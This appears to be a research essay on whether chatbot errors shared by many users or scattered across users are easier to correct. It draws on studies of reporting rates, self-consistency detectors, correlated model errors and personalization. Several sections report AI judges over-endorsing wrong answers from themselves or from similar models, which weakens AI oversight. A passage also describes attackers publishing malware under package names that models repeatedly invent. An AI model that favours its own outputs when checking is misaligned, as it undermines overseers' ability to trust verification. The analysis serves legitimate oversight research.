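The users send about 50 reports whether the errors are shared or scattered. Each shared error gets about five reports, while about 50 of the scattered errors get one each and the other 9,950 get none.

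Lowering the threshold to a single report would not close the gap. The checker would then correct about 50 scattered errors, each for a person who already doubted it and reported it. For a shared error, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 holders reports it is 99.3%, and that report can help up to 999 others who may have suspected nothing. The teacher and the financial adviser help other people in much the same way when they complain about an advert.

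Fact-checkers can collect reports from private conversations, for example through tiplines for WhatsApp users, but only when a user suspects a message is wrong and forwards it.

### What the company can see

An error that leaves no public record may still be in the developer's logs. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a document about the model's safety and performance, describes a test that used ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI checked whether the model repeated the error, and one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so significantly less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The company can therefore learn from an error that only one user flagged. But OpenAI says these conversations are especially prone to hallucination and don't represent ordinary use, so they can't be used to estimate how common scattered errors are.

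Companies could also look for informal complaints. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of the developers' follow-up messages and found that about 7% of all turns were negative, more than ten times the share that received a rating. If every negative message were a usable report, r would rise to 7%, and an error that 100 people held would prompt action about 97% of the time instead of 1.4%. This is optimistic, because a correct answer may also annoy a user. An error that only one person held would still never produce the three reports needed to prompt action.

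Checkers don't need matching reports if they respond to a kind of error instead of to each example. The Red Cross archive didn't need two readers to ask for the same non-existent document before it warned everyone that chatbots invent catalogue numbers. One such warning applies to thousands of scattered errors, so the figure of 10,000 corrections is an upper limit. But the warning doesn't identify the false numbers, so each reader still has to check.

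### If people suspect shared errors less

The model assumes people are equally likely to report an error however many others share it. Those who think shared errors are harder to correct would reject this assumption, since they expect shared errors to arouse less suspicion. Suppose people are a tenth as likely to suspect an error, and therefore to report it, when it is shared. Then r falls to 0.05%, the 1,000 holders send half a report between them on average, and the chance of a correction falls from 87.5% to about 1.4%. That is about the same chance as for an error held by 100 people at the original r.

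Shared errors still seem easier to correct, since even 1.4% is better than zero, but this comparison leaves out people who doubt an answer and discard it without telling anyone. In the WhatsApp study by Eltigani and colleagues, users showed some doubt about more than a third of the bad answers, far more than the 0.5% who report an error in the model.

Suppose people doubt a third of the scattered errors on their own and stop believing any wrong answer they doubt. Suppose also that every correction reaches everyone who needs it. The table shows how many of the 10,000 wrong answers people stop believing, through their own doubts or the checker's corrections.

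| Effect of sharing on doubt and reporting | Scattered errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,300 | 9,200 |
| Three times rarer | 3,300 | 3,200 |
| Ten times rarer | 3,300 | 470 |

Shared and scattered errors are about equally hard to correct if people doubt and report an error a third as often when others share it. Scattered errors are harder to correct if this effect is smaller, and shared errors are harder if it is larger. The answer therefore depends on how people's doubts and reports change when others share the error, which none of the user studies above measured.

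The effect should be small among people who never compare their chatbot's answers with anyone else's, but could be large in a class that goes over its homework together. It could also be large for inherited misconceptions, because users who already believe a myth have little reason to question a chatbot that repeats it, just as people who agree with a stereotype have little reason to question an advert based on it. Sharing could also make reports more common, for example if people complain about an answer after seeing others do so.

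### Errors that stay with one person

A single scattered error may matter less than a shared one, even if it is harder to correct, because it misleads only one person. But there can be many more scattered errors. In the example, the scattered pattern has 1,000 times as many distinct errors as the shared one, so the average user is misled just as often. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the danger to the person who takes it doesn't depend on whether anyone else received the same advice.

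The total harm can still differ, because voting and averaging remove most scattered errors but not shared ones. Criminals can also exploit shared errors. Wachter and colleagues cite research showing that language models sometimes invent the same non-existent software package repeatedly. An attacker can publish malicious code under that name and wait for programmers to install it. If the model invented a different name for each programmer, the attacker would have little chance of guessing one.

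A scattered error starts with one person but can spread when that person repeats it. Checkers also have less reason to spend time on scattered errors, because each one does limited harm. Suppose a fact-checker has time for ten corrections, and correcting a shared error would help 1,000 people while correcting a scattered one would help only one. The fact-checker would sensibly choose the shared errors, leaving the scattered ones uncorrected even when someone has found them.

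## The case that correction depends on whether the checker makes the same mistake

On the third view, an error's chance of correction depends mainly on whether the checker makes the same mistake, because a fact-checker who picks up a shared error still has to recognise that it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot tells a million people that humans have three lungs. The first biology teacher to read this in a pupil's homework will correct it. If the chatbot tells them that cracking their knuckles causes arthritis, a teacher who believes it too may mark it correct. Both errors reached a million people, so the number of recipients can't explain the difference.

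### The survival rate of an error

The survival rate of an error is the probability that the checker is wrong in the same way, given that the AI is wrong:

s = P(checker makes the same mistake | AI is wrong)

A checker who remembers a different wrong year for the Bob Marley museum still has a reason to look the date up, so an error is harder to correct when the checker is wrong in the same way.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 users two wrong answers. Among experts, 2% believe the first and 70% believe the second. The table shows how often each error survives if the experts judge independently. The numbers are invented.

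| Who checks | Error that 2% of experts believe | Error that 70% of experts believe |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 2% | 70% |
| Three experts, any of whom can reject the answer | 0.0008% | 34% |
| Three experts, who decide by majority | 0.12% | 78% |

A majority vote among experts makes an error more likely to survive if most of them would believe it, because Condorcet's theorem works in reverse when most voters are wrong. A scattered error that 70% of experts would believe is as likely to survive as a shared error that 70% would believe, even though the scattered error reached only one user.

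But the survival rate, s, matters only if somebody checks. If the chance of a check is c, the chance of catching the error is c(1 − s). An error that 70% of experts believe has a 30% chance of being caught if it is always checked. An error that only 2% of experts believe has about a 1% chance of being caught if it reaches an expert one time in a hundred. The first two views are largely about c, since they concern suspicion and matching reports. The third view is most convincing for errors that already reach a checker, such as those in marked homework.

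*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure something close to the survival rate before they adopt an AI tool. Doctors would diagnose a set of cases without AI, and the hospital would run the model on the same cases and count how often both were wrong. In the paper's hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, doctors are wrong on 9.5%, the model is wrong on 7.5%, and both are wrong on 1.5%, compared with 0.71% if their errors were independent. The doctors therefore misdiagnose 20% of the cases the model gets wrong, about twice their usual rate. The survival rate could be lower than 20%, because a doctor and a model may both be wrong but give different diagnoses.

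Errors can coincide even when neither side has learned from the other. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 independently written versions of a computer program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Shared failures are expected when some inputs are harder than others, because even programs with different designs fail on the hard ones.

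### Misconceptions that models learn from people

Inherited misconceptions may be especially likely to survive checking, because the checker may have learned them from the same culture as the model. The best-known test for them is *TruthfulQA*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021). They wrote 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. They use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely given a model's training text.

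The best model the researchers tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but unhelpful answer, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. One explanation is that larger models are better at reproducing their training text, including the superstitions in it.

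The researchers discarded draft questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the 58% is not an estimate of how often it was truthful in ordinary use. The 94% comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. It shows that someone who looks things up can avoid most popular misconceptions, but it is weak evidence of how many people hold them. The same error could therefore have a high survival rate when a teacher marks from memory and a low one when the teacher uses a reference book.

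Newer models do much better. In 2025, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced a version of the benchmark with one true and one false answer to each question. It reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance and that the most capable models now often scored highest. It credits much of the improvement to the training that developers do after a model has learned from raw text. Developers may also target questions like these during that training, so progress on famous myths may not extend to obscure ones.

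A model could score well above chance without knowing which myths are false, because true answers to questions about myths often contain a "no" or "not". In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as their length and how many negative words they contained. It identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions.

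The 2026 test on autism showed that inherited misconceptions have not disappeared. Its results also indicate roughly how often people would fail to correct them. If a model repeated the myth that autistic people have no empathy, about 85% of the human participants could object. Participants did much worse on the statements as a whole, which suggests that some of the other myths would go uncorrected much more often. But they were not professional checkers, and a specialist in autism should do better.

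### Checking a model against itself

Many automatic checkers ask the same model the same question several times. If the model is guessing, its answers should vary, and the variation serves as a warning. A common way to measure it is semantic entropy, which works as follows:

1. The checker draws several answers to one question, often ten, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. A program groups the answers that mean the same thing, by testing whether each implies the other.
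3. The checker calculates −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers give the same year, 0.69 if they split evenly between two years, and 2.30 if they give ten different years. The checker treats high entropy as a sign of error.

Here the model is its own checker, so the survival rate is the chance that it repeats its mistake. That chance is 70% for the wrong year in the earlier example and close to zero for the invented catalogue numbers. The errors that survive this check are therefore the ones that many users share, and the first and third views lead to the same answer.

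Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well such checks work on repeated errors. They took the model's most probable answer to a question, then drew 15 more at random. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error if any of them differed in meaning.

They counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The questions came from two sets, SciQ for science and TriviaQA for trivia. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes, but asking again would expose a smaller share of them.

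Tan and colleagues then compared several detectors using a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and tossing a coin scores 0.5. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
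|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a classifier that reads a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than chance on self-consistent errors. This was almost inevitable, because Tan and colleagues selected errors that did not vary across repeated answers, whereas some correct answers do vary. Semantic entropy's scores on self-consistent errors were similar for the other three models tested, between 0.36 and 0.54. The other rows are more informative because those detectors do not compare repeated answers. All of them were still worse at detecting self-consistent errors than other errors.

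Inherited misconceptions seem to be errors of this repeated kind. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 older open models on TruthfulQA and on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, while varying the layout of the prompt. Most errors on TruthfulQA stayed the same, but on Med-HALT most of the largest models changed their answers to at least half the questions. Even so, when asked to choose a drug for a pregnant woman, Llama 3 8B Instruct picked tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, whatever the order of the options. Scores from the four detection methods the researchers examined separated stable answers from unstable ones more reliably than right answers from wrong ones.

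A person may therefore accept an inherited misconception because they believe it too, and an automatic check may pass it because the model keeps repeating it.

### Checking with a second model

A different model may not repeat the error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Kim and colleagues found a much higher figure, 60%, mainly because they counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also counted questions that the second model got right, which is the relevant measure for a checker. Adding a second model improved detection for every model tested, as the last row of the table shows.

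The second model has to judge the answer fairly, however. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. They measured resemblance with a score called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 49% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on 3%, so they would agree on 52% by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, their CAPA score is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option. Kim and colleagues say it may be preferable to their own measure when those probabilities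 are available.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The more similar a model was to a judge, the more of its answers the judge marked correct, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this was legitimate, since accurate models are similar because they give the same correct answers. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the exam.

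This shows that similarity is correlated with favourable marks, not that it causes them. Goel and colleagues say that a causal test would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable. They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, a second model will become less useful as a checker.

Newer studies support the finding about judges. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers about medical images without knowing which model had given each answer. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. At those odds, a model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) studied 18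 models and found that judges were more likely to over-endorse answers from models whose errors resembled their own.

Evidence from stronger models is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to check whether the work of AI agents met a list of requirements. On average, the checkers' errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Some checkers were too strict and others too lenient. These were marking errors, though, and two models that mark differently could still repeat the same false claim.

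If a second model helps, it could be because it is different or because it is better. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that separates the two effects. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that each of two models accepts a false claim, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The probability that both accept the claim is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap from chance alone, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Dividing the total by p₁ gives the survival rate. In the next table, the first model accepts 20% of false claims. The table uses average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured, 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family. The error rates are invented.

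| Checker | Checker's error rate | Correlation ρ | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first model | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| From a different family | 20% | 0.26 | 41% |
| From the same family | 20% | 0.36 | 49% |
| From the same family, but more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 32% |

Choosing a checker from another family helps, but in this example halving its error rate helps more. The study covered 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. Pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. Under a second way of reading the models' internal activity, the figures were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the particular models mattered far more than whether they were related.

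In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), one review by the model that wrote a text and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so here too the outside model's ability may explain the gain. The test used only 30 documents, and the origin of some of its records is uncertain.

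Adding more checks has a limit, which *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyzes for answers that must pass several checks in a row. Suppose each checker has an independent 20% chance of accepting an error in nine-tenths of cases, but all checkers accept the remaining tenth because they share a blind spot. One check lets through 28% of errors, two let through 13.6%, and five let through just over 10%. More checks of this kind cannot reduce the figure below 10%. Five fully independent checks that each let through 28% would let through only about 0.2%.

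### When human checkers use AI

A human checker who consults AI may repeat the AI's mistakes. Suppose a pupil gets a wrong answer from a chatbot, and the teacher, who doesn't know the right one, asks the same chatbot. If the error is shared, the teacher will probably get the same wrong answer and mark the pupil correct. If it is scattered, the teacher will probably get a different answer and have a reason to look further.

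*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 416 people recruited online. They judged 3,957 items, including factual questions and conversations in which an AI might be lying, and the researchers took the most common answer from each group of three. Without help, the groups were right on 36.7% of the items that the model Sonnet got wrong. When participants saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, the groups' accuracy on those items fell to 20.6%. The candidates often included the right answer, but participants rarely chose it when the model's first choice was wrong.

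This loss barely showed in overall accuracy, which went from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it, because participants did better on the items that Sonnet got right. When Gemini instead helped by dividing each task into smaller ones, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on Gemini's mistakes fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would conclude that this help had improved its checkers. The researchers caution that differences between the groups might explain some of the change.

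Even when people work without AI help, their errors are not fully independent of models' errors. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and model errors in forecasting were also positively correlated. In that study, telling models to anticipate human mistakes or argue against the human view did not reliably make the errors more independent.

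The order of work also matters. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model and a doctor each listed possible diagnoses. When the model answered after the doctor, its list included all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. In another trial, doctors who received wrong advice from a model were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. Amoei and colleagues therefore recommend that doctors record their own judgement before they see the model's.

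Another approach is to give checkers the AI's evidence without its verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked Gemini's sentences with help from an AI fact-checker that searched the web. Participants relied on the fact-checker too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. When they saw only its search results and quotations, they did better where it was right and no worse where it was wrong. The researchers let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and gave the other 15% or so to people with this evidence. Together they were 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But as participants gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the kinds of help that steered them towards a verdict made them less accurate.

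## How often different users get the same wrong answer

Comparing two chatbot answers reveals a mistake only if the answers differ, so it matters how often different users get the same wrong answer. Researchers have measured how often a model gives the same answer when asked again, how much its answers change with the user, and how often different models choose the same wrong option. Many of these studies recorded whether answers agreed but not whether they were true, and both are needed to estimate how many errors users share.

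### From agreement to shared errors

Suppose two people ask the same model the same questions, each with one correct answer. Each person gets a wrong answer at a rate e, and their answers differ at a rate D. Their answers differ when only one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate x for each person, or when they get different wrong answers, which happens at a rate y. So D = 2x + y.

Now take one person's wrong answers. The other person was right on some of those questions (x), had a different wrong answer on others (y) and had the same wrong answer on the rest (W). So e = W + x + y. Combining the two equations gives:

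W = e − (D + y)/2

Since y can be anything from 0 to D, W is between e − D and e − D/2, and it can't be negative. If 10% of answers are wrong and the two people's answers differ on 4% of the questions, they get the same wrong answer on 6% to 8% of the questions. So each person shares 60% to 80% of their errors with the other.

In the earlier example of 1,000 users, any two users in the scattered pattern disagreed on 19% of the questions, so they could have given the same wrong answer on at most 0.5% of all questions. In the shared pattern, users never disagreed, so they had all their errors in common.

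When a model gives two people different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. So if their answers differ on 20% of such questions, at least 10% of all the answers must be wrong. Agreement doesn't limit the error rate, because a model that always gives the same answers could be right every time or wrong every time.

### Repeated questions to one model

In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) tested how much answers change when the question stays the same. They sent 200 questions that called for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity. Each system received each question 50 times with the location set to Germany and 50 times with it set to the United States, for a total of 60,000 responses in four days in July 2026. When they compared pairs of responses from the same system to the same question, with the same country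 setting, the two lists began with different items in 32% of pairs. On average, only 60% of the items in a pair of lists appeared in both.

But the researchers measured agreement, not accuracy, so the 32% is not an error rate. A question about good board games, for example, has many acceptable first answers, and in about 41% of the pairs that began differently, each list also contained the other's first item. The researchers also excluded questions with a single answer, such as who carried the US flag at the 2014 Olympics, where a disagreement would prove that at least one user had received a wrong answer. Nobody was logged in, so users' saved memory and past conversations could not affect the answers.

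Agreement depended heavily on the type of question. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the list, it was about 0.2 higher for objective questions than for subjective ones. It was 0.13 higher for questions the researchers wrote than for questions from real chatbot conversations. Studies that use researchers' own questions may therefore make chatbots look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

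Differences in what the engines found on the web explained little of the variation. Even when two ChatGPT responses came from the same search query and cited the same websites, their agreement averaged only 0.82.

Requests for practical advice seem to get more consistent answers. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 270 questions about digital security and privacy from real conversations and put each one to five models ten times. The models answered between 90% (Qwen 3) and 97% (Llama 4) of the questions consistently.

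This test was more lenient than counting changes in the first item of a list. Three models picked out the sentences in each response that addressed the points on a checklist, and software scored how far the sentences from two responses implied each other. A question passed if its average score over all 45 pairs of responses was above 0.5, so it could pass even if some responses conflicted. Highly rated responses sometimes did conflict. For example, one Claude Opus 4.7 response to a question about whether HTTPS makes a website safe listed two guarantees, encryption and validation of the site's domain, while another said encryption was the only one.

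The figures of 32% and 3% to 10% therefore measure different things, but we should expect a difference in this direction. A model that has learned the one right answer to a question will give it nearly every time. When a question is open-ended, the model can spread its probability over many good answers, so variation isn't the warning sign that it is for a factual question.

Llama 4 was the most consistent of the five models but had the lowest scores for quality. Its average score reached 7 out of 10, the threshold for a good answer, on only 47% of the questions, compared with 98% for GPT-5.5. About 143 questions fell below the threshold, but Llama 4 answered only seven questions inconsistently, so it must have given consistent but inadequate answers to at least 135 questions, half of the total. Some of these answers will have been incomplete rather than false. Others contained errors, such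 as the claim that Google Workspace can automatically delete inactive accounts.

Accuracy can also vary a great deal from one conversation to the next. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) cites a 2024 audit that tested three chatbots with prompts based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. For up to 53% of the prompts, sending the same prompt in a new chat produced a response of different accuracy. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked each multiple-choice prompt three times and found inconsistent answers to up to 21% of them.

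### When a model repeats an invention

A model can invent the same thing many times, although invented references are the standard example of scattered errors. *Skills That Don't Exist*, a 2026 study, looked at recommendations of skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. The researchers sent 500 prompts to seven model configurations ten times each and checked whether the recommended skills existed. When a prompt led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent a skill, the most common invented name for that prompt appeared in 7.8 of the ten runs on average. For 53% of these prompts, the model gave the same name all ten times.

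If Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives one user the name of a skill that doesn't exist, then about four times in five it will give the same name to another user who sends the same prompt, so these errors are shared. One likely reason is that models sometimes reuse the names of familiar software packages or tools. Another is that some names are easier to guess than others. A tool that converts PDF files has a few obvious names, but no false catalogue number is a more natural guess than any other. The figures are for identical prompts, and real users would word their requests differently.

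Rough numerical estimates show a similar pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimates of unfamiliar quantities. When a model answered the same questions twice, the errors in its two sets of answers had a correlation of about 0.9 on three of the four question sets and 0.73 on the other. Subtracting the model's average answer to each question removed almost all of this correlation.

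Each user's answer combines the same underlying mistake with its own random noise. In the formula for averaging, the mistake is the common part of the error and the noise is the private part. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, answers from any number of users give at most as much information as 1/0.9, or about 1.1, independent estimates.

Two people can share an error of this kind without receiving the same number. If the true figure is 5,000, one person might hear 900 and another 1,000. The small difference wouldn't lead either of them to suspect that both answers were far too low.

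### Different facts for different groups

The studies above gave the model no information about the user. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as abortion access or the US trade deficit. They repeated each request with descriptions of 100 fictional Americans, giving details such as age, sex, education and occupation. Software then converted each response into numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar each pair of responses was. A score of 1 would mean that the software detected no difference in meaning.

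Similarity averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4. Answers were most alike on the trade deficit, where there are standard statistics, and least alike on changes in housing costs.

Some of this variation is random, so the researchers also gave every model the same description and the same question 100 times. For 20 of the 25 models, responses to different people were less similar than repeated responses to one person. The same was true of only 14 models when the researchers compared just the names mentioned in the responses, such as those of organisations. The descriptions seem to have changed the emphasis of the responses more than the facts. The comparison is rough because the repeated question covered only one topic, genetically modified food.

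In two cases, the responses fell into groups that matched the users' characteristics. Qwen3 Max began some responses to a question about whether the US border with Mexico is secure with facts about enforcement, and others with facts about geography. Users who received the enforcement version averaged 39 years old and were 51% female, while those who received the geography version averaged 21 and were 64% female. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave people under 21 a simpler response, which compared border documents to a library card.

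Banyas and colleagues found differences between groups but didn't check whether any of the facts were true, so their results don't show that any group received false ones. But a false simplification for young people would be hard for a school to catch. All the pupils in a class could receive it, so they wouldn't find the error by comparing answers, and a teacher who asked the same question from an adult's account might get a correct answer.

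### Errors that come from a user's history

*When Personalization Misleads*, the study in which small models learned from larger ones, gives an exact definition of an error caused by personalization. Let x be a question, u a user's history, and p(y | x, u) the probability that the model gives answer y when it has both. Sun and colleagues count an error when both of these conditions hold:

- the y with the highest p(y | x, u) is wrong
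- the y with the highest p(y | x) is correct

The definition uses the most probable answer, so it excludes errors that come only from a random draw. It also excludes cases in which the history replaces one wrong answer with another. Such a change doesn't make the model less accurate, but it could turn a shared error into a scattered one.

To find these errors, Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, PFQABench. It contains long conversation histories for 500 users, with one factual question and one personal question for each user. They chose factual questions that resembled the user's past conversations but whose answers weren't in them. They expected the model to mistake personal details for relevant facts.

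The user's history often led the models to give wrong answers. The researchers tested three models with four ways of supplying the history, and accuracy on the factual questions ranged from 9% to 40%. They then added a detector that removed the history's effect on the model's internal activity when that effect seemed likely to cause a factual error. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy rose to between 75% and 86%. These effects are large, but the researchers picked questions likely to confuse the models, so the results don't show how often personalization causes errors in ordinary use.

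In the experiment on learning, the small models playing pupils were 10.5% less accurate on average when their teacher had a user's history. Each pupil questioned its teacher about something it couldn't answer alone until it judged that it understood, and then took a final test. But the teacher with the history was told to answer concisely, while the ordinary teacher was told to explain its answer in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner. Some of the difference may therefore come from shorter explanations.

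Adding a version of the researchers' correction to the teachers with a conversation history improved the pupils' accuracy by 7.0% on average, which suggests that the conversation history accounted for much of the loss. But the pupils were small language models. A human pupil might notice that an answer about science or history had drifted towards details of an old conversation, or might trust the answer more because it sounded familiar.

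Personalization might scatter errors, since users have different histories. The benchmark can't test this because it has only one factual question for each user and doesn't put the same question to users with different histories. Similar histories could also produce the same error. If thousands of people have asked a chatbot about holidays in Rome, it could be more likely to tell each of them, wrongly, that a film director was born there.

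### The same wrong option from different models

When people doubt a chatbot's answer, asking a different company's chatbot changes the answer more than asking the same one again. In the study of list questions, average agreement was 0.69 between two responses from one chatbot and 0.51 between responses from two chatbots. The gap was about half as large (0.87 against 0.78) in the quarter of comparisons where the question left the least room for variation. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first every time. Perplexity listed the same three sports in all 100 of its responses, and Kambala was not among them.

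Vasilyev found a similar difference in judgements about politics. For 30 days in autumn 2026, five chatbot configurations rated the effects of 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5. Two configurations gave ratings with opposite signs in about 4% of same-day comparisons. For most configurations, switching to another chatbot changed a rating more than asking the same one 25 days later. These judgements have no correct answer, so they show how much chatbots differ but not how often they share an error.

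Researchers need questions with known answers to measure shared errors. Kim and colleagues, whose 2025 study of correlated errors includes the hiring example, used two public collections of multiple-choice results. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong.

| Source of the results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
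| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The figures for random choice differ because most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options and the HELM questions have four. Every pair of models in the Hugging Face collection, and 97.5% of pairs in the HELM collection, agreed more often than random choice would predict.

In the HELM results, this agreement grows with accuracy. The researchers' statistical model predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction is about 74%. Some pairs agreed much more often, including a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions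 they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between those two models.

These agreements distort the results when one model marks another. In the researchers' test, the judge's answers served as the answer key. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of the questions and a weaker model on 60%, with both right on 55% and both wrong on 15%. If they choose the same wrong option in a third of their joint errors, the judge will mark 60% of the weaker model's answers correct (55% + 5%), which matches its true accuracy. If they agree on 60% of their joint errors, as the HELM models did, the judge will mark 64% correct (55% + 9%).

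Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. Judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't recognise a correct answer to a question it gets wrong.

### Independent models that fail on the same hard questions

Two independent models can get the same questions wrong because some questions are harder than others, and this effect can be large. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. Each of two models has a 5% chance of getting an easy question wrong and an 80% chance of getting a hard one wrong. On any given question, one model's result has no effect on the other's.

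| Questions | Number | Errors by each model | Questions both get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Hard | 20 | 16 | 12.8 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 13 |

Both models have an overall error rate of 20%. If their errors were uncorrelated, both would be wrong on 4 of the 100 questions (20% of 20%), but both are wrong on 13. The correlation between their errors is 0.56, and it comes entirely from the difference between easy and hard questions.

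The same can happen with the choice of wrong answer. Suppose each question has three wrong options, and one is so tempting that it gets 80% of all wrong answers, while the others get 10% each. When two independent models are both wrong, the probability that they choose the same option is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 66%. That is twice the rate for random choice and slightly higher than the 60% that Kim and colleagues measured on HELM.

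Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, investigated how much of the measured agreement could arise in this way. They reanalyzed results from the same two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from psychology for estimating people's ability from test results. In the version they used, which gives each model a single ability score, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is:

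Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θ is the model's ability, d reflects how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a probability. The researchers used these probabilities as their baseline and counted only agreement beyond it as evidence of monoculture. This excess was much smaller than under the earlier baselines. For some pairs of models, it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative, so they agreed a little less than independent models would.

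But the baseline adjusts for more than the difficulty of each question. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so the baseline could also account for a wrong option that is especially tempting. If all the models have learned the same popular myth, the option that states it will look like a difficult item, and the analysis will attribute their agreement to the question instead of the inherited misconception. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

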